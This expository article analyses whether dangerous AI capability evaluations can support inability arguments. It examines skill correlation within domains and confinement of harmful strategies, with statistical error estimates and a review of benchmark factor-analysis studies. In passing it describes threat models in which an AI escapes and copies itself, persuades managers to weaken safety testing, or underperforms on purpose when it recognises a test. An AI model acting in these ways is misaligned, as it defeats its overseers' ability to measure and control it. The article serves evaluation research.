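# Do dangerous AI skills cluster in a few domains? Two assumptions behind capability evaluations

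## What capability evaluations infer and the two assumptions they rest on

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Developers of the most advanced models and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests before release. Many of the tests check whether a model could cause severe harm, either by helping a person break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon, or by doing something comparably destructive with nobody directing it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes evaluations as structured tests of a model's capabilities "in a given domain". A domain is a group of tasks that evaluators treat as one area of skill, such as cyberattack or biology.

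The word "capability" has no agreed definition. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that researchers usually credit a model with a capability when it does well on tasks of some type. Studies that chose different test items have disagreed about whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs. One remedy the paper proposes is to write the claim as f|<sub>A</sub> ≈ g, where f is the model, g is a function that performs the skill correctly (addition, say), and A is the set of inputs on which the model matches g. "The model can add" then becomes "the model matches addition on these inputs". A test samples a few points in A, so any claim about the rest of A, or about inputs outside it, needs a further argument.

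The programme of testing for dangerous capabilities took shape with *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper is now a historical document, but most later practice follows its outline. It named nine skills to look for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (knowing, for instance, whether a test is under way) and self-proliferation (the ability to escape and run copies of oneself elsewhere). It recommended that developers delay training or hold back release if the results were worrying. Few such tests existed at the time. ARC Evals had checked GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation, and Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model must lead an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

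Developers have since tied results to capability thresholds, skill levels at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. If a model falls below the threshold, the developer can make an inability argument, that the model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm. This is a strong claim because, as Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define it in *Safety Cases*, it has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction. It was also the main argument available for some years, and Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers were relying primarily on it to claim that the systems of the day could not cause a catastrophe.

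### How an evaluation reaches its verdict

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote two papers in 2024 on what these tests can support. The first, *Declare and Justify* (2024), breaks the practice into four steps:

1. Evaluators list the ways in which a system could do severe harm. This is threat modelling, and each entry is a harmful strategy: a course of action by which the system, or a person using it, could cause the harm.
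2. They design proxy tasks, safe test tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. Nobody can responsibly check whether a model can make a bioweapon by having it make one.
3. They try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. The prompting, tools and extra training that they use to bring out its best performance go by the name of elicitation.
4. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for example by adding safeguards or holding back release.

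Clymer and colleagues illustrate how much a proxy task can differ from the harm. If the feared outcome is that terrorists develop a bioweapon by asking a chatbot for detailed instructions, the proxy task might be to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. For a system that gathers money and power by copying itself across the internet, the proxy might be to use a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

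The fourth step covers success only. When the model fails, the usual conclusion is that it is safe to deploy, and this conclusion enters without a step of its own. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

- The model failed the proxy tasks, although evaluators tried hard to make it succeed, so it lacks the skills that those tasks measure.
- A model that lacks those skills is also weak at the untested tasks in the same domains.
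- Every strategy for severe harm needs some skill from those domains.
- So the model cannot carry out any such strategy.

The first line depends on elicitation. The second and third are the two assumptions at issue here. If a developer gives up either one, they can report that the model failed some tasks but can't draw a conclusion about harm.

### The two assumptions

The **correlation assumption** is that skills within a domain correlate strongly enough for a few tested tasks to indicate how a model would do on the untested ones.

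**The confinement assumption:** every strategy by which a system could cause severe harm depends on skills in a small, known set of domains.

Suppose a model does badly on a set of cyber tasks that all involve finding memory errors in programs and writing code to exploit them, so its evaluators report weak cyber skills. The same model is excellent at spotting badly configured login systems, which the tests left out, and an attacker needs only that skill to enter a hospital's network. The correlation assumption fails here because the harm comes from a skill within a tested domain that did not correlate with the tested skills.

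A developer might thoroughly test a model only in cyber and biology and correctly find it weak across both. The confinement assumption would still fail if the company then used the model as an adviser and it talked senior managers into weaker safety testing and looser controls on a far more dangerous successor. Balesni and colleagues list a scenario of this kind among their threats. No further cyber or biology test, however good, would have warned of it.

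Both assumptions reduce the work evaluators have to do. If skills within a domain rise and fall together, evaluators need not test all of them. If every harmful strategy requires skills from a few domains, they need not think of every strategy, because even an attack nobody has imagined will fail if it needs a skill the model lacks. A skill that a strategy cannot succeed without is a bottleneck skill, and confinement is the assumption that every harmful strategy, known or unknown, has a bottleneck inside the tested domains. There is some reason to think bottlenecks are common. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its research strategy, argues that if performance jumps suddenly on only one narrow skill, other skills will probably become the bottleneck for real-life tasks, which limits the danger. This argument covers only probable cases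 and does not establish which domains contain the bottlenecks.

By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an AI does not always need to excel broadly to cause harm. A narrow ability can matter a great deal if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision, and several moderate abilities may be enough when combined in a suitable workflow.

The correlation assumption probably seems plausible largely because related skills tend to go together in people. Someone who can answer graduate questions in virology has usually learned a good deal else about the subject. Anwar and colleagues warn that the abilities of language models may have a different "shape" from human ones. In one example, GPT-4 became much worse at a counting task when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, a difficulty that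 no person who can count has. GPT-4 has long been surpassed, so the example is weak evidence about current systems, but it does show that a pattern of skills familiar from people has to be checked in models before anyone relies on it.

Separability, which is easy to confuse with these two assumptions, is the degree to which skill in one domain can be absent, removed or kept low while general ability stays high. It differs from correlation, which concerns only the skills within a domain. Biology skills might correlate almost perfectly with one another, and a developer might still produce a capable general model without them by keeping biology texts out of its training. Confinement is a claim about strategies and the skills they need, so its truth doesn't depend on what any particular model can do. Separability affects how long inability arguments can last. Clymer and colleagues expect that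 a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous skills, so they rate the argument as scaling poorly.

### The same assumptions in the literature

*Declare and Justify* gives its own list of assumptions that must hold before a model's failure on a test is reassuring. Comprehensive threat modelling means that evaluators have covered the space of dangerous capabilities. Proxy task validity means that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one. Adequate elicitation means that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

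Confinement roughly corresponds to comprehensive threat modelling, and correlation to proxy task validity. If evaluators miss a strategy, their threat model is incomplete, but confinement still holds if that strategy needs a skill from a tested domain. Proxy tasks lose their validity when there is a path to the dangerous goal that the evaluators did not anticipate. Correlation fails if that path uses another skill from the same domain, and confinement fails if the path uses skills outside the tested domains.

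Balesni and colleagues come closer to stating both assumptions. They write about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, but apply the assumptions to inability arguments in general. "Capability set completeness" means that evaluators have identified every capability that could lead to harm. "Task suite completeness" means that the tests cover all of those capabilities or, failing that, that poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. This second option is the correlation assumption. They consider neither condition easy to meet, because there is no agreed procedure for making a threat model complete and it is often unclear how far ability, or the lack of it, carries over between related tasks.

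Barnett and Thiergart judge each assumption separately for people who misuse a model and for a system acting on its own, and they find misuse the easier case for both assumptions. Their second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), explains most of the difference. For misuse, evaluators have a clear standard to meet, which is to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They can recruit specialists who know how attacks work, and they need to consider only the abilities that a human could bring out of the model. They can also bring out those abilities in ways the public can't, such as by using versions of the model without safety training or by training it further on the dangerous task.

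There is no such bar for an autonomous system. It may use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit, so the test has to come close to the limit of what the system can do, and *Declare and Justify* finds it unclear how anyone could justify a claim to have reached that limit. The system may also think of things that people would not. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that notices biological threats human experts miss. Finally, the system may do badly on purpose if it recognises the test and has something to gain by looking weak.

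Even misuse, the easier case, is hard to evaluate. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important threats, and they point out that evaluators lose their advantage once the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stolen or published. Developers now routinely publish the weights of models not far behind the best. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts models with public weights 3 to 12 months behind the leaders, depending on the skill. Anyone can retrain such a model and take as long as they like to search it for skills, and together these people will try far more things than one evaluation team could. For these models, the difference between misuse and autonomy narrows, at least in terms of who has the better tools.

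### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model has a skill if some combination of prompts, tools and further training produces the performance, so one success is enough to show that it does. Showing that the model lacks the skill would mean ruling out every such combination, and evaluators can try only a few. Barnett and Thiergart say that a success therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound.

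In their main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error, in a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and a way of working. The model now exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The model itself had not changed, so the 5% score had underestimated its ability because of the set-up. Near misses are also poor evidence of safety, because a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

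Success is also limited evidence, because it proves only the skill that the proxy task measures, in the conditions of the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that whether this skill carries over to the environments, tools and permissions of a real attack is a separate question.

How much a failure can show is a matter of dispute. Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests of behaviour cannot establish upper bounds at all, however thorough they are. Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic. If evaluators train a model on worked demonstrations of a task and it still cannot do the task, they count this as strong evidence of inability, at least for the methods that the demonstrations contain. They also recommend showing a margin of safety, for instance by finding that the model fails much easier versions of the task. Nobody seriously worries that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could cause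 a catastrophe under some clever prompt. (The statistics depend on the kind of harm as well: Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that for common harms a clean result can even be stronger evidence than a single observed failure of safety.)

The two positions are fairly close in practice. Failing a test is convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the model is far below the threshold, but much weaker evidence when it is close. In the domains that evaluators have studied most, the leading models are now close to the threshold or past it. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, several developers report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" level of biological or cyber risk, and current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Where models are still well below the threshold,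 evaluators have measured that gap only on the tasks they chose. The gap is reassuring about other tasks only to the extent that skill at the chosen tasks is correlated with skill at the others.

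## How correlation between skills limits the error of a test

When evaluators test one skill to estimate another, the size of the error depends on how strongly the two skills correlate. A statistical model from psychology can be used to calculate this error. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that all intellectual activities share one basic function and that whatever remains is specific to each. Holzinger and Swineford later added factors for groups of similar tests, which gave the bifactor model. Psychologists rarely used it for its first seventy years, and it then became a standard tool (Eid, Krumm and colleagues, *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, 2018). Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted it to more than 4,000 language models from a public leaderboard.

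### The three parts of a score

Tests use different scales, so the first step is to standardise the scores. A standardised score of 0 is the average over some set of models, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation (one "spread", for short) above it. If the scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the models are within one spread of the average.

A model's score on a task then has three parts. The general factor, G, stands for whatever the scores on all tasks have in common. A model with a high G tends to do well on everything, from law exams to writing exploits. The domain factor, D, is what the scores in one domain share beyond that. A model with a high cyber factor is better at cyber tasks as a group than its general ability would suggest. The specific part, S, belongs to a single task and covers a knack for it or a gap in it, along with the luck of the particular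 test run. As a formula:

score = √a · G + √b · D + √c · S, where a + b + c = 1

G, D and S are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights a, b and c are shares of the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If a is 0.75, the general factor G explains 75% of the variance between models. Two tasks in the same domain share G and D, so their correlation is a + b. Tasks in different domains share only G, so their correlation is a. The correlation assumption is that a + b is close to 1.

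It matters how much of S is luck, because evaluators can average out luck by repeating a test, but they can't detect a skill specific to an untested task by repeating the tests they have. There is some evidence that S is more than luck. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models a battery of psychological tests and found that working-memory tasks correlated at only 0.076 across models, compared with 0.317 in people, even though the tasks measured the models very consistently. The calculations below are the author's own and treat all of S as real skill.

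### How much error the tests leave

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a general factor explains 75% of the variance in ten common benchmarks. We assume the same share here and, for now, no domain factor. The other 25% is then specific to each task, and any two tasks correlate at 0.75.

Before any test, the best guess about a model is that it is average, and the standard deviation of the error is one spread. If the correlation between two skills is 0.75, the best guess for the untested skill after one test is 0.75 times the tested score. A model that scored 2 spreads below average on the test should be about 1.5 below average on the other skill. The guess is less extreme than the test result because some of the bad result probably came from factors specific to the tested task, which don't affect the other skill. The variance of the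 error is 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, so even a correlation of 0.75 reduces the standard deviation by only a third, to 0.66.

Further tests help because their specific parts average out. With n tests and a correlation of r between any two tasks, the standard deviation of the error is

√(1 − n·r² / (1 + (n − 1)·r))

For r = 0.75, this gives 0.54 after five tests and 0.51 after twenty. It never falls below 0.50, because an unlimited number of tests would determine G exactly but not the part specific to an untested task, which has a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.50.

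Now suppose that 15 of the remaining 25 percentage points belong to a domain factor and only 10 are specific to the task. Tasks within a domain then correlate at 0.90, and tasks from different domains still correlate at 0.75. The error about an untested skill depends on where the evaluators ran their tests:

| Number of tests | In the same domain as the untested skill | In other domains, each test in a different one | All in one other domain |
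|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Because skills within a domain are strongly correlated, a single test inside the domain lowers the error further (to 0.44) than any number of tests outside it (0.50 at best). Many tests inside the domain lower it to 0.32. The last column applies to evaluators who test only cyber skills and then draw conclusions about biology. Their error stays at 0.61 or above because they cannot tell a high general factor from a high cyber factor.

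This advantage disappears if there is no domain factor. An extra cyber test then predicts an untested cyber skill no better than a chemistry test would, and the error stops falling at 0.50 with either kind of test. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found that subject labels added little beyond one general factor in a hard academic exam, though its sample of 29 models was too small to exclude weaker domain factors.

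A strong common factor can also make early warning harder. Developers often watch for precursor skills, which they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous ones. *Declare and Justify* points out that the precursor and the dangerous skill may arrive together if a third factor produces both. A high correlation would then make a test of today's model more informative, but might leave little time between the first warning and the danger. Precursors would still give early warning if they were much easier than the dangerous task.

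### Why many untested skills make the error worse

A developer who makes an inability argument has to worry about every untested skill, not just one. An attacker will use whichever skill turns out strongest, and the more untested skills there are, the further the strongest is likely to be above its predicted level.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution as 5.015 standard deviations. Because the distribution is symmetric, the highest draw is on average half that distance, or 2.51 standard deviations, above the mean. If evaluators predict the same level for 100 untested skills, with independent errors of 0.50 spreads, they should therefore expect the strongest skill to be about 1.25 spreads above the prediction. This expected gap is 0.77 spreads for ten skills and 1.12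 for fifty, so it grows more slowly as the number of skills increases. Thorough testing inside the domain cuts each error to 0.32 spreads, which reduces the expected gap for 100 skills to 0.79.

The effect on a safety claim is larger than these averages suggest. Suppose danger begins one spread above the predicted level on every skill. With an error of 0.50, any given skill has about a 2% chance of being over that line, and the chance that at least one of a hundred skills is over it is about 90%. Cutting the error to 0.32 reduces the 90% to about 8%. A larger margin would also reduce it. If danger began two spreads above the prediction, the chance would be about 0.3% even with an error of 0.50. Being over the line on one skill would not be enough for harm if the strategy also needed others, but a developer who relies on inability could no longer claim that the model lacks that skill.

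### What changes if the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the errors are normal and independent, but independence is doubtful whenever there is a domain factor. If evaluators have tested only other domains, their predictions for all hundred skills in the untested domain leave out the same D, so the errors are partly correlated. The expected excess of the strongest skill falls from 1.25 to 0.79, because only the skill-specific parts differ between skills. The chance that some skill is more than one spread above its prediction falls from 90% to about 31%.

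Correlated errors are therefore less alarming on average, but some models will have a much higher domain factor than anyone predicted, and such a model will exceed its predictions on most of the domain at once. For strategies that need several skills from the same domain, this is worse than underestimating a single skill. Whatever the correlations, the expected largest of n normal errors with standard deviation σ is at most σ·√(2 ln n). For a hundred skills and a standard deviation of 0.50 spreads, this limit is 1.52 spreads. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper on random networks, uses the same result in a proof.

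This ceiling holds only if the errors are normal. If they instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, which produces extreme values more often, the expected excess among a hundred independent skills rises from 1.25 to 1.59. The errors would look more like this if most skills were ordinary and a few were exceptional. That pattern would be hard to rule out with a few tests, because evaluators would have to happen to test the exceptional skills.

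The example also gives every task the same weights, which is unrealistic. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that some pairs among 19 reasoning tasks correlated at 0.93 and others at 0.11. Testing one task in the first kind of pair leaves an error of 0.37 in predicting the other. In the second kind, the error is 0.99, almost as large as with no test. Tasks that share a label also don't necessarily share a domain factor. After removing the general factor, Hardy and colleagues found that the division into benchmarks explained only part of what scores still had in common.

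The spread also depends on which models are in the set. A set that runs from very small models to the best ones has a wide range of general ability, which increases both the spread and the correlations. In a narrower set, such as the leading models, the variance of G might be only a quarter as large. In the first example, without a domain factor, this would reduce the general factor's share of the variance from 75% to 43%. The smallest possible error would still be 0.50 of the old spread, but that is 0.76 of the spread in the narrower set. Even when the correlation is high across a broad leaderboard, evaluators can therefore be much less able to tell apart the models they are deciding about.

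### From a set of models to a single model

These are all between-model correlations, which describe how skills vary across a set of models that developers trained in broadly similar ways. But a developer wants to draw a conclusion about one model. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with people. Faster typists tend to make fewer errors than slower ones, but, as *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* points out, the same person may make more errors when typing faster, so the correlation across typists can be a poor guide to how speed affects one typist's errors.

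Statisticians call two variables ergodic when they are related in the same way within a person as between people. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, since taller people are usually heavier and a child who grows taller also becomes heavier. Ergodicity tends to fail when two kinds of performance depend on one limited resource. People who have more of the resource do better at both, but a person who uses more of it for one has less for the other. Computing power for training seems to be such a resource. A developer with more of it can improve a model at everything, but if the amount is fixed, extra training on cyberattack leaves less for biology.

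Even if one general factor explains most of the differences between language models, the skills of any one model may move separately when its developer changes its training. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar pattern in simulated populations. Each person varied over time along two, three or four dimensions, but a single factor could still fit the differences between people adequately.

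The invented scores below illustrate the earlier example, in which evaluators tested skill with memory errors but not with badly configured logins. Models A to E had ordinary training. The last row shows model B after its developer trained it further on login systems.

| Model | Exploiting memory errors (tested) | Spotting badly configured logins (untested) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 25 |
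| C | 50 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 65 |
| E | 90 | 90 |
| B after further training | 25 | 80 |

Across models A to E, the two skills correlate at 0.99, and the best-fit straight line predicts the untested score to within about 5 points. For the retrained model, which scores 25 on the tested skill, the line predicts an untested score of 26, but the true score is 80. The further training also slightly lowered the tested skill, so the evaluators would be more confident that B is safe than they were before.

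Adding more models to the set might not expose the problem. If the leaderboard held twenty near-copies of each ordinary model, the retrained model would lower the correlation only from 0.99 to 0.97. Near-copies are common. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on their leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so thousands of entries contain far fewer independent cases.

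Real training choices do appear to move scores in opposite directions. After allowing for model size and other differences, Hardy and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor for instruction-following (by 1.82 units) and lower on the factor for a benchmark of "soft" reasoning (by 1.03 units). They suggest there may be a trade-off between the two. The second estimate varied considerably when the analysis was repeated. Both estimates come from comparing different submissions, which is weaker evidence than testing one model before and after retraining.

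Another reason for caution is that much of the correlation between skills exists because bigger models are better at most things. When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. In *CogBattery* the largest component likewise shrank from 39% to 27% of the variance. The correlation is therefore little help in judging a small model that became good at one thing through specialised data. The estimate for an ordinary model is no worse, since evaluators usually know roughly how large it is. Kearns also doubts that language models form a population in the usual statistical sense, because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests and because the available models change so quickly.

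For a new model made by the same methods as the rest, the set is still a reasonable guide, and errors of 0.32 or 0.50 may be about right. The error is harder to estimate for a model tuned for one domain, and better statistics might not help. Eid and colleagues examined whether general ability or specific abilities predicted the school grades of 219 young people. A statistical model in which only general ability mattered fitted the data very well, and so did one in which only the specific abilities mattered. Evaluators could face the same ambiguity if they asked whether success in real cyberattacks depends on general ability or on cyber skill. Both answers could fit the results for every AI model tested so far, yet lead to different predictions for one whose developer had raised its cyber skill alone.

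## What benchmark scores show about correlation between skills

Most estimates of how strongly skills correlate in language models come from leaderboards, which list many models' scores on the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Two leaderboards supply nearly all the data. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, covered models with public weights and accepted new ones until March 2025. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, tests models from all the main developers and still publishes scores.

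Researchers who analyse benchmark scores agree that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They disagree about whether a single factor accounts for this. If it does, evaluators could use a few tests of almost any kind to estimate how good a model is at skills they did not test. If there are several factors, evaluators have to find out which skills group together and then test each group separately.

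### How researchers extract factors from scores

Both standard methods start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher standardises every column and calculates the correlation between each pair.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to the next. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would increase the variance without limit. When all the benchmarks correlate positively, this first component is close to an average score. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so an eigenvalue of 9.53 in a table of twelve benchmarks means the component explains 9.53/12, or 79.4%, of the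 total variance.

Factor analysis models each benchmark score as a weighted sum of shared factors plus a separate part for that benchmark, like the model in the previous section. The weights are called loadings, and software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. If the factors are uncorrelated, squaring a loading gives the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. Principal component analysis has no separate part for each benchmark, as Kearns points out. If an odd answer format lowers some models' scores on a benchmark, the components include that effect as though it were an ability.

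The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor explains more variance than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the table of benchmark scores, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in nearly all the random tables.

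The last step, rotation, can change the result a great deal. Suppose two cyber tests correlate at 0.80, two biology tests also correlate at 0.80, and each cyber test correlates with each biology test at 0.60. Factor analysis can describe these correlations exactly with either pair of factors below.

| | General factor | Cyber versus biology | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
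| Loading of each cyber test | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Loading of each biology test | 0.84 | −0.32 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Share of the common variance | 87.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |

The unrotated solution has a dominant general factor, while rotation gives two equally important factors, one mostly for cyber and one mostly for biology. If the researcher lets the factors correlate (an oblique rotation), each test loads only on its own domain's factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.75. More data of this kind could not show which of the three descriptions is right, because they all predict the same correlations.

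Kaiser's rule keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1, so it would keep just one here, since the second eigenvalue is 0.6. But the domains still matter to evaluators, because one cyber test predicts the other with an error of 0.60 standard deviations, while a biology test predicts that same cyber test with an error of 0.80.

### Evidence for one dominant factor

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to fit a theory of human intelligence to scores from 591 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Kearns, they assigned the tests to abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit with those abilities as separate factors. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor, on which every test loaded, and a second factor combining reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and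 explained 65.6% of the variance. Two other groups found something similar that year using principal component analysis. The first component explained about 80% of the variance in Ruan and colleagues' table of 77 models and seven benchmarks, and about 70% in Ren and colleagues' analysis.

The models in those studies are now well out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, the source of the 75% share in the earlier error calculations, used 156 models and ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

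Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores taken from the same leaderboard on 6 July 2026 to test whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work and the use of software tools, measure anything distinct. The table had twelve benchmarks and 421 rows, although one model could fill several rows with different reasoning settings. The main results come from the 96 rows that had all twelve scores. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis retained one factor because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57.

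Zhu had fixed four hypotheses, with thresholds, before the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | It has over 50% of the common variance | Held (74.5%) |
| The dominant factor is tied to release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and adjusting for date lowers its share by at least 15 points | Date explained 50.5%, but the share fell by only 14.9 points, so this part failed |
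| Economic benchmarks form their own factor after the adjustment for date | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which they load most heavily | Failed (it kept only one factor) |
| Several factors predict economic benchmarks better than a single index does | The overall gain is clearly above zero, and most of the four benchmarks show one | Held with the best-fitting methods |

Missing a threshold by 0.1 points means little, especially as the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The shares are also unstable. When Zhu kept one row for each underlying model, which left 89, the dominant factor's share rose to 90.2% and the fall after adjusting for date was 24.1 points, enough to pass. Whatever the exact size of the effect, a good part of the general factor seems to reflect the fact that newer models are better at most things. (These shares come from a solution with three factors,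 because a single factor would have 100% of the common variance by definition.)

The fourth hypothesis comes closest to what evaluators do. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven left a typical error of 0.474 spreads. The error formula from the previous section gives 0.48 for eleven tests with this table's average correlation of 0.79. The one-factor calculation therefore works well here, although a match this close is partly luck. Using three factors cut the error slightly, to 0.433. This gain reversed with decision-tree methods, but those were less accurate overall. The three factors also helped predict the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic skills.

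These two studies of recent models are less independent than they look, because they use data from the same leaderboard and probably include some of the same models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the one-factor view furthest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes it as a single number for each model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho and colleagues, which, as Zhu describes it, puts 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. In outline, it assumes that

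expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The software estimates all three numbers together from whatever scores exist. Two models that never took the same test can therefore still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

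The index is useful for following progress, but it assumes a single dimension, so it cannot by itself be evidence for one. Under the formula, a model with a higher C is better at everything. If a developer trained a model to be exceptionally good at cyberattacks, the extra skill would appear only as a gap between the model's actual and predicted cyber scores, and anyone who looked only at the index would miss it.

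### Evidence for several factors

In a separate article on benchmark scores, Epoch AI also reports a second component, which distinguishes models that are strong at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. In agentic tasks, a model works through many steps with software tools. Two models with the same index value can therefore have different skills, and agentic skill is the one closest to cyberattack.

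Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the first factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models, all released by early 2023, on 27 tasks and kept three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), prediction of the next word (31%) and reasoning (17%). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single factor. However, the sample was very small and the three factors fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit for which psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

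Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including ones they named "long-document comprehension", "social and ethical judgment" and "graduate-level reasoning". The factors often cut across subject and format. Two question-answering tests, GPQA and TriviaQA, loaded on different factors, while a mathematics test shared a factor with a test of faithful summaries. MedQA, a medical exam, loaded with legal questions on a factor for specialist knowledge, but GPQA, which includes graduate-level biology, did not. An evaluator who treated biology as one domain could be combining tests that load on different factors.

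The eight factors held up in several checks. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared with small changes, and removing any one task made almost no difference. The researchers also used twelve tasks to estimate each of 20 held-out models' results on the full set, with a mean squared error of 0.095. If this is in standardised units, the typical error is about 0.31 standard deviations, similar to the best case in the previous section. However, they had chosen the twelve tasks that shared most with the others, and they measured the error across all 44 tasks, including those twelve.

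Chatbot Arena rates models by asking people to choose between the answers of two models. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores correlated with Arena ratings at 0.73, while a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86. The eight skill scores may describe models in more detail, but there was no sign that they predicted people's preferences better.

Kearns used a much larger sample of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with scores on the 19 reasoning tasks mentioned earlier. Parallel analysis indicated five factors. The largest accounted for 72% of the common variance and the next for 16%. Kearns argues that the largest factor mostly reflects model size and misleadingly suggests a single general ability. In his preferred analysis, which includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor disappears and three factors account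 for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

This is weaker evidence against a general factor than it appears. Kearns also ran the S-shaped version without model size, and the three factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because he transformed the scores, and including size made almost no difference. A similar transformation had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, where it raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. It is still quite possible that size produces much of the general factor, but the change from one large factor to three does not show this.

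Kearns's three factors also appear at different model sizes. Scores on the first, which covers simple counting and parsing, start to rise in fairly small models, while scores on the third, which covers tasks with many steps, rise mainly in the largest. This could mean there are three kinds of ability. Part of the difference could also come from difficulty, because easy tests mostly separate weak models from average ones and hard tests separate strong models from the rest. Tests of similar difficulty can then group together as a separate factor even if all the tests need the same underlying ability.

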